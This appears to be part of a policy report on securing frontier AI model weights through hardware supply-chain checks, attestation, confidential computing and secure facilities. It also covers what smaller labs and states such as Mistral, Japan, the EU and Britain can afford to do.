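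The lab would inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, using X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. Before accepting a delivery of accelerators, it would also test a sample to check whether they block the rest of the server from protected memory, produce valid attestations and reject firmware without the right signature. These tests can reveal a missing or broken security feature but, like other inspections, may miss a hidden function.

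The standard doesn't get around this problem. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who alters a chip during manufacturing could bypass all the other protections, and they ask chip makers to guard against it at every stage. They think the Pentagon's Trusted Foundry programme could be useful for some components, but private companies can use it only if they are working for the government. For most supplier checks, the draft refers labs to general US guidance on supply chains, which two labs could follow with very different rigour. Apple's published procedure for photographing and checking its servers is more specific about what inspectors do.

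RAND's recommendations are stricter about who may sell to the lab. At SL5, a lab may use outside hardware only if well-informed, highly reliable sources have vetted the supplier thoroughly and continue to do so. RAND suggests the national security community could give labs a short list of trusted providers. Software would have to come from the lab itself or from a similarly trusted source. Staff would examine every device on the isolated network about once a week for signs of tampering, such as drill holes or replaced cables. RAND also recommends formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design behaves as specified, for the hardware most critical to keeping the weights safe.

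A government list would help because intelligence agencies may know which companies a rival has infiltrated, and a lab usually can't find that out. But the lab would have to trust the agencies, and an agency could recommend a supplier it has compromised itself. The CIA, for example, secretly co-owned Crypto AG and weakened the encryption machines the company sold.

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, later proposed in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the US Commerce Department map the AI supply chain from manufacture to installation, including shipping routes and places where someone could tamper with equipment. The map would identify parts with only one source or with a source in a hostile country, and list alternatives with their cost and performance. The government could then approve trusted suppliers, stockpile critical parts and perhaps pay for domestic production of the most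 critical ones. This plan is more selective than the control Harris and Harris describe, because the government would decide part by part whether a domestic factory was worth the money.

Under the standard, if the risk of buying a critical component is unacceptable, a lab can have its own version developed. The lab should then keep the source code, tests and build tools so that it can maintain the component itself.

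### Pressing chip makers early

Some protections have to be in the accelerator itself. Thiergart and colleagues want each chip to have a built-in root of trust, memory that it can isolate from the rest of the server, encrypted links to other accelerators and protection against physical tampering. It should also run only signed code.

A chip maker can't meet most of these requirements after it sends the finished design to the factory. Labs that want suitable accelerators in 2028 therefore have to ask earlier, while the architecture can still change, and write the requirements into their contracts.

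Frontier labs are better placed to do this than the Pentagon was with IBM, because they are among the largest customers for AI chips. Chip providers are also already taking part in the project, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Even so, Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether accelerators that meet their requirements will be available in time.

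### Attestation and open roots of trust

With attestation, an accelerator can prove what it is before it receives the weights. It signs a record of its firmware with a built-in key, much as Google's Titan chips do, so that another computer can check the record. Under the standard, accelerators would also check each other before exchanging data, without relying on the servers around them.

Like Google's checks, this can't reveal a flaw in firmware that the lab has approved. It also works only if the built-in key stays secret. Scher and Thiergart saw protecting that key as the main security problem for chips that report their location, because anyone who extracted it could fake the report.

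Attestation also differs between products. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found no common standard for verifying protected computing across hardware such as AMD's processors and Nvidia's GPUs. A lab that buys from several suppliers therefore has to write and maintain more verification software, and has more places to make a mistake.

Open designs make the root of trust easier to examine. OpenTitan, which Google and several partners announced in 2019, is an open-source design for a security chip. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started together, is a design for a block built into a larger chip, and ASPEED has adopted it. The standard requires a root of trust in the accelerator but doesn't specify either design.

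Even with an open design, inspectors would have to check samples of the finished chip. Wide adoption also reduces the benefit of using different suppliers, because a flaw in Caliptra could affect every manufacturer that uses it, although more people will be looking for that flaw.

### What confidential computing can and can't protect

Confidential computing processes data in a hardware-protected area that the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to read. In the version Thiergart and colleagues want, weights arrive encrypted, and only the accelerator can decrypt them. A compromised BMC, main board or operating system could still interrupt the work but couldn't read the weights. The lab would need to trust fewer suppliers with its secrets, without replacing any of them.

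Experts strongly support confidential computing. It was one of only two points on which the 32 people RAND interviewed for its 2024 study overwhelmingly agreed. Gekker and colleagues consulted more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society, who ranked it fourth in importance among AI security measures. Gekker and two co-authors disclose that they work for a company that sells AI security services, but they don't list confidential computing among the measures that help its business.

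Current products fall short of the standard. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area in the server's main processor to isolate their memory and verify code, so the lab must also trust that processor. Commercial suppliers also generally exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, September 2026) reported that researchers defeated memory protections in Intel and AMD processors using control of the server's software and brief physical access. Labs therefore still need guarded rooms and careful control of who handles the servers.

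The software also has a gap, because a series of operations can leak data even if the lab has approved each one separately. Thiergart and colleagues see promise in firmware that allows only approved sequences, and in combining many steps into one larger program that the lab can check as a whole. They don't yet know whether either will work for training and research.

Gekker and colleagues found that most current projects protect finished models while they answer questions, and that training receives less attention. They also describe a large gap between demonstrations and working systems. For instance, staff need to monitor a protected system and investigate incidents, but the protection is supposed to stop them from looking inside.

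### The secure weight module

RAND's most ambitious proposal is a sealed device that would store a model's weights and run the model, but have no function for exporting the weights. It would allow limited fine-tuning (further training on new examples), and a tamperproof case would protect it from physical attack. The device resembles the hardware security modules that banks use to protect encryption keys, which let the owner use a key but not read it.

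RAND considered this far more robust than its other measures, because even a group of employees acting together couldn't copy the weights through the device. It expected labs at SL5 to use such modules for every model in service, which would let them serve customers while keeping the protection. The leaders Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked the module eighth in importance.

In 2024 RAND knew of no working version of such a module. A frontier model runs on many accelerators that constantly exchange data, so the module would have to be very large, or many modules would have to work together securely. Designers would have to prevent users from reconstructing the weights through repeated questions or fine-tuning. The module would not stop someone from misusing the model through its normal interface. Because the security of the weights would depend on the module, a lab would have an unusually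 good reason to control its design and watch its manufacture.

### Doubts about cost and timing

Some of RAND's experts doubted that SL5 was attainable, and the measures that would most harm productivity and workplace culture were among the most controversial. A lab might adopt the SL5 label and quietly weaken the rules when they slow its researchers down. The standard offers little protection against that, because the lab's own chief security officer or site security manager would certify its buildings. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question. They also doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

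Isolation may cost as much as ownership. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, and proposes that the US government own them. TSMC's Arizona plants cost about $22 billion each on average. But a secure data centre would also protect against hackers, intruders and dishonest employees, whereas a chip factory would leave most of those threats in place.

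The timetable may be the most serious weakness. The standard is for labs on the verge of automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028, and they quote the head of Anthropic, who wrote in January 2026 that AI might be only one or two years from building its successors by itself. If either is right, labs could have such models before they have SL5 protection. Recent estimates put leading labs at about SL3 or below. The SL5 team is still building mock SL5 data centres with frontier labs, according to MATS, a research training programme that lists a member of the team.

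Nevo proposes starting with small facilities that only run finished models. In an emergency, a lab could move a model to one of them if it discovered after training that the model was too dangerous to leave where it was. These facilities would be quicker to secure than a whole training site, but a thief could still copy the model before the lab moved it.

RAND advises labs to get the basics right before paying for the higher levels, and to start early only on measures that take years. Some of the standard's measures don't require new chips or buildings. A lab could put a second encryptor on the lines between its sites or draw up a ranked list of its suppliers now. It could also try an outbound cap on one research system to see how much work it disrupts.

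## What smaller labs and smaller states can do

Most AI developers have far less money than the labs Thiergart and colleagues had in mind, and most countries have no foundry that could make an accelerator. Neither group can own much of the supply chain, but both can choose which part to own and what to demand from the companies that own the rest.

### What a smaller lab could afford to own

Mistral, a French lab founded in 2023, is rich by European standards and wants to run its own infrastructure. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of about €21 billion ($24 billion), according to Landauro and Howcroft in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*. Anthropic's valuation was nearly 40 times higher. Mistral expected to reach $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of the year.

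Mistral's yearly spending on computing isn't public, but its announcements allow a rough estimate. w.media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* (2026) describes a €4 billion programme in France and Sweden, with a target of 200 megawatts by 2027. If Mistral spends that money evenly from 2025 to 2027, it would spend about €1.3 billion, or $1.5 billion, a year.

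Two of Mistral's purchases have published prices. It borrowed $830 million to buy 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips for a site south of Paris (Laurent, 2026, *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU*). A Swedish data centre will cost €1.2 billion and initially provide 23 megawatts (heise online, *European AI Autonomy*). The table compares these prices, and two from earlier sections, with the estimated yearly budget.

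| What the lab might own | Published cost | Compared with $1.5 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Design of a custom chip | $300 million (10 nm process, 2015) | A fifth |
| 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips | $830 million | Just over half |
| Swedish data centre and its computing equipment | $1.4 billion | Nearly a full year |
| Average TSMC plant in Arizona | $22 billion | Nearly 15 years |

Mistral can't afford the factory, which would cost almost as much as investors think the whole company is worth. A custom chip is also less affordable than it looks, because a small lab has few chips over which to spread the design cost. Over 13,800 chips, $300 million comes to nearly $22,000 each before manufacturing, while Mistral's loan works out at about $60,000 for each finished Nvidia chip. Anthropic could spread the same sum over its reported first batch of 200,000 chips, at $1,500 each. The $300 million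 figure dates from 2015, and a design for a newer process would probably cost more.

That leaves the servers and the work of running them, which Mistral has chosen. Other companies provide the premises. Eclairion, a French specialist, built the data centre near Paris, and *€1.2 billion investment in Sweden to enhance European AI infrastructure* (Milburn, 2026) reports that Mistral will install its equipment at EcoDataCenter's site in Sweden. According to Techzine, TSMC makes the GB300's processors on its 4 nm process. A blockade of Taiwan would therefore stop Mistral's deliveries along with everyone else's. But Mistral decides who may touch its machines, what software they run and when to install patches. Salt Typhoon and the F5 intruders exploited failures in this kind of work.

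### Renting from a large cloud provider

A lab with a tenth of Mistral's budget will probably rent servers. Renting gives it security it could never build, such as Google's Titan checks and a large provider's guards and monitoring staff. But it gives up most of its ability to inspect the systems it uses, because a tenant normally can't open the server, choose the BMC or read the provider's own security logs.

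The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) warns that using outside services can leave it unclear which company is responsible for what, and that sharing equipment with other customers adds risk. According to American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), no US federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data centre. A lab that wants these checks has to ask for them in the contract.

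The provider can also cut the lab off. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services, including email, to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, because the European Union had sanctioned it. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court. In June 2026 the US government limited foreign access to two of Anthropic's advanced models, a move that Landauro and Howcroft describe as spurring Europe's search for independence.

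A lab can also lose a rented data centre to war, but renting from a large provider may still be safer than owning in that case. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck three Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. American Security Project calls this the first publicly confirmed military attack on AI-capable data centres. Amazon's customers can move to its sites on other continents, while a lab that owns only one building has no other site to use.

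A lab that rents its computing can prepare for a cut-off fairly cheaply. A one-terabyte model fits on a portable drive, so the lab can keep an encrypted copy of its weights and code where the provider can't reach it. It should guard that copy, because each extra copy is another one that could be stolen. It should also agree terms with a second provider in advance and test the move at least once. During a shortage, a provider with no contract to serve the lab may have no accelerators to offer.

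Organisations that only use AI can also run models on their own isolated machines. Nobody can remotely withdraw a model that runs this way, though the customer may stop getting better versions. Mistral lets customers download many of its models, and Telecompaper's *Microsoft cements AI infrastructure alliance with Mistral in multibillion-dollar deal* reports that Microsoft will offer Mistral's models for "disconnected" environments.

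Moving to a European provider changes the dependence but does not end it. Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) describes a choice for customers between processing in Europe and in the United States, but allows limited transfers to subcontractors outside the chosen region. Both options run on Nvidia equipment.

### Contracts and checks on delivery

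The Australian centre's guidance is the closest thing smaller labs have to a common checklist. The centre published it in October 2025 with the backing of the NSA and agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and Britain, and updated it in March 2026. The guidance is advisory, so each organisation decides which measures to adopt.

Most of the guidance concerns training data, models and software. The agencies say that AI hardware mostly carries the same risks as ordinary computers, plus some from the accelerators' drivers and firmware. They recommend accepting only signed drivers and firmware, and turning on verified boot, in which a machine checks its start-up software before running it. They also recommend separate management networks with their own logins and audit records. These measures address the weaknesses that researchers have found in BMCs. The agencies also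 tell organisations to ensure hardware is "free from malicious content", but they give no method for proving it, and Britain's inspectors never found one for Huawei.

The advice on suppliers is more useful to a lab without its own hardware team. The lab should identify the manufacturers, distributors and subcontractors behind a product and require them to report flaws and incidents as soon as they discover them. Contracts can include audit rights, continuity-of-service requirements, and rules on where a cloud provider stores the lab's data. A lab might also set a reporting deadline, since F5's customers waited nine weeks to hear that the company's source code had been stolen.

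A small customer has more influence over a server assembler or data-centre operator that wants its business than over Nvidia, which won't rewrite its terms for a small buyer. Assemblers and operators also know where many of the lesser parts came from. The American Security Project names Chinese suppliers of circuit boards (Victory Giant), optical transceivers (Innolight) and liquid cooling (Lingyi iTech and Feilong), but offers no evidence that any of them has tampered with a product. A lab can use such a list to decide which parts to check more closely, starting with the transceivers, because they carry its data.

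Verified buying costs little because it mainly means checking sellers and serial numbers with the manufacturer. Before connecting a new device to anything important, the lab can compare its firmware with the manufacturer's signed version. Mistral's GB300 chips belong to the Blackwell generation, so they can also attest to their own firmware.

Mistral could even photograph every server, as Apple does, if the server maker supplied reference images. If each server holds four of Mistral's 13,800 chips, Mistral has 3,450 servers to check. At two hours each, the work would take 6,900 hours, or about a year for four full-time employees.

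### Keeping the strictest protection for a few machines

A lab with limited money should work out which of its models would do harm if stolen. Anyone can download the open models Mistral publishes, so a spy gains nothing by stealing their weights. The danger with these models is that a customer might download an altered copy. Digital signatures let the customer check that a file hasn't changed since Mistral signed it, but they can't reveal tampering that happened earlier.

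Mistral's secrets worth guarding are its unreleased models and those it trains on a customer's data. A rack of 72 GB300 chips would cost about $4.3 million at the price implied by the loan, or 0.5% of the total purchase. Mistral could put one rack in a locked room on an isolated network, cap the data leaving it, and run its most sensitive finished models there. One rack is far too small to train a large model, so weights would still be exposed during training. Confidential computing could reduce that exposure on the main cluster without new buildings.

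A lab that plans to keep all its models secret can't economise in the same way. If it also expects a capable state to want them, it may need to rent space in a secure government or allied facility, or avoid training models it can't protect.

### What Japan, the EU and Britain are paying for

Governments tend to use "sovereignty" for two aims. Sovereignty over supply means that chips keep arriving even when another country wants to stop them. Assurance against tampering means having good evidence that the chips do only what they should. A domestic factory, as in Arizona, mainly serves the first aim. Inspection serves only the second, because testing imported chips doesn't help a country that can no longer buy them.

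Public programmes in Japan, the EU and Britain are mainly about supply and industrial growth. They aim at different layers.

| Programme | Money committed | Layer | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: Rapidus | About ¥1.7 trillion ($12 billion) in state support by mid-2025 | Leading-edge manufacture (2 nm) | Working test transistors in July 2025, volume production planned for 2027 |
| EU: Chips Act of 2023 | Target of €43 billion, public and private, by 2030 | Manufacture, research lines and design | TSMC plant under construction in Dresden, Intel's German plant cancelled in 2025 |
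| Britain: chip strategy and AI hardware purchases | Up to £1 billion over ten years from 2023, and a promise in 2025 to buy up to £100 million of AI hardware | Chip design | Strong design firms, several under foreign ownership |

Rapidus is the most ambitious of these. Eight large Japanese companies, including Toyota and Sony, set it up in 2022 to make chips that no Japanese factory could make, using technology from IBM. By mid-2025, its state support was only about half the cost of an average TSMC plant in Arizona, and Rapidus expected to need about ¥5 trillion to reach volume production. Test transistors show that the process can work, but not that the factory can produce large processors with few defects at a price customers will pay, which is much harder. If Rapidus succeeds, Japanese labs will have a source of advanced chips that a blockade of Taiwan wouldn't stop, but the factory will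 still need ASML's machines.

The EU spread its effort more widely and set a target of 20% of world chip production by 2030. In 2025 the European Court of Auditors judged that the EU was very unlikely to reach this target, citing a Commission forecast of 11.7%. The Dresden plant will make chips for cars and industry on processes several generations too old for a leading accelerator. Europe is strongest in chipmaking machines, because of ASML. Countries that depend on ASML have a reason to keep selling to Europe, although its machines don't themselves give a European lab any chips.

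Britain is supporting chip design rather than trying to build a leading foundry. It has promised to spend £100 million as the first customer for British startups' AI chips if they perform well enough, so it pays nothing if they fail. That sum is only a fraction of what it takes to develop a modern accelerator, so the startups also need private investors. Foreign takeovers are another problem for this strategy. SoftBank of Japan controls Arm and bought Graphcore, Britain's best-known AI chip company, in 2024. Meanwhile, Isambard-AI, the supercomputer Britain opened in Bristol in 2025, runs on more than 5,000 Nvidia chips.

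Server assembly is a cheaper part of the supply chain that gets less attention. Bull, a French computer maker, and Taiwan's Foxconn plan to build Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems in Europe, with first tests in the Czech Republic and final assembly in France, according to the small news site ChatAI's *Mistral Brings New AI Infrastructure Online as France Expands Its AI Footprint*. This wouldn't help much in a blockade, because the processors would still come from abroad, but it would give European inspectors a nearby place to examine circuit boards and load firmware under supervision. For assurance that hardware hasn't been tampered with, that may be worth more than a foundry making chips for cars.

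A very small state can buy a stake in a company instead. Luxembourg and a European fund both invested in Mistral's September round, according to Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI into its next* (2026). Samsung led the round, so Europe's best-known lab also has a large Korean investor. As with Washington's stake in Intel, shares alone give a government little say over daily security. The government would have to negotiate for a guaranteed amount of computing or a right to inspect.

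### Sharing laboratories and orders

Britain's centre for examining Huawei's equipment needed about 40 specialists for that one company alone. Few smaller countries could staff such a centre, but several could share one, or each could examine a different component and pass its findings to the others. About 30 countries already accept one another's certificates for security products under the Common Criteria arrangement, though only up to a fairly modest level of testing.

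Sharing also makes inspection more likely to find a rare implant. Suppose one server board in 1,000 contains an implant, and inspectors always recognise it when they see it. A country that examines 30 boards has a 3% chance of finding one. If ten countries examine 30 each and share the results, the chance rises to 26%. Like other sampling, this does little to catch tampering with a single shipment.

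The partners would have to trust each other with unpatched flaws, which intelligence agencies prefer to keep to themselves. The NSA helped write the allied guidance and also altered routers bound for export. A joint laboratory therefore needs a rule requiring it to tell the manufacturer and all members about a flaw at the same time, with no exceptions for any member's intelligence agencies.

Pooled purchasing can help secure supply. Mistral wants 1 gigawatt of capacity by 2030, which would cost about €20 billion at the price per megawatt implied by its current programme. To help finance it, the company sells "European Compute Units", which commit customers for around five years with no early exit (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*). The first five buyers are ASML, Amadeus, Capgemini, the shipping group CMA CGM and Caisse des Dépôts, a French state financial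 institution.

The buyers get a claim on scarce computing that none of them could easily have secured alone, but almost none of the capacity existed in August 2026, so they also risk Mistral building it late. Stanciuc notes that ASML's order is weaker evidence of demand than an outsider's would be, because ASML is also an investor in Mistral. A group with this much to spend could also have required a list of components, independent inspection of sample servers and first claim on spare parts, terms that a single small customer would struggle to get.

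Governments can pool orders too. The EU's Chips Act lets the Commission buy chips on behalf of several member states during a declared shortage. In December 2025 the United States, Japan, South Korea, Britain and others signed the Pax Silica declaration on AI supply chains, but it is a statement of intent that doesn't require signatories to deliver chips to one another in a crisis. After the American limits on Anthropic's models, allies have good reason to want a firmer promise, such as a fixed share of a foundry's output during an emergency.

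### Who section 1513 binds

A government that buys AI can also set security rules for its suppliers. The United States took a step towards this in section 1513 of its defence act for 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025. The section requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework for the physical security and cybersecurity of AI that the Pentagon acquires. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the framework must cover theft, tampering, insiders and supply-chain risks such as counterfeit parts. Its strictest level must provide protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems".

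For now, the duty falls on the Pentagon. Once it has changed its procurement rules, they will bind companies that have an agreement with it to develop, deploy, store or host such AI. That would include a lab that sells the Pentagon a model and a cloud company that runs the model for it. A lab that sells only to businesses and the public wouldn't be bound, however capable its models are. A server maker that only supplies a lab with a Pentagon contract wouldn't be bound either, although the lab might pass the requirements on. The definition doesn't mention nationality, so a foreign lab with a Pentagon contract would also have to comply.

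It is less clear how much hardware the rules will reach. The section covers "all associated components" of an AI system, but its examples are source code, weights, methods, data and evaluation software. The mention of counterfeit parts suggests that the Pentagon could choose to include servers and chips.

The Pentagon may be slow to produce the framework. Congress set no deadline and asked only for a status update by June 16, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). The law firm expects the rules eventually to influence the wider market. But Congress told the Pentagon to build on CMMC, its existing certification scheme for contractors, which took years to come into force. On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended the scheme's second phase, leaving contractors mostly to assess themselves.

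Congress also requires the Pentagon to weigh security against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, doubt that the Pentagon will give security much weight, because Secretary Pete Hegseth declared in a January memo that "speed wins".

A smaller state can write similar conditions into its own contracts without waiting for the US government. It would need a standard to cite, and IAPS recommends that governments develop one specifically for AI data centres, starting with current good practice and adding protection against state attackers later. A common standard would help small buyers most, since they can't afford to audit each supplier. If several countries adopted the same standard, suppliers would have more to lose by refusing to meet it.
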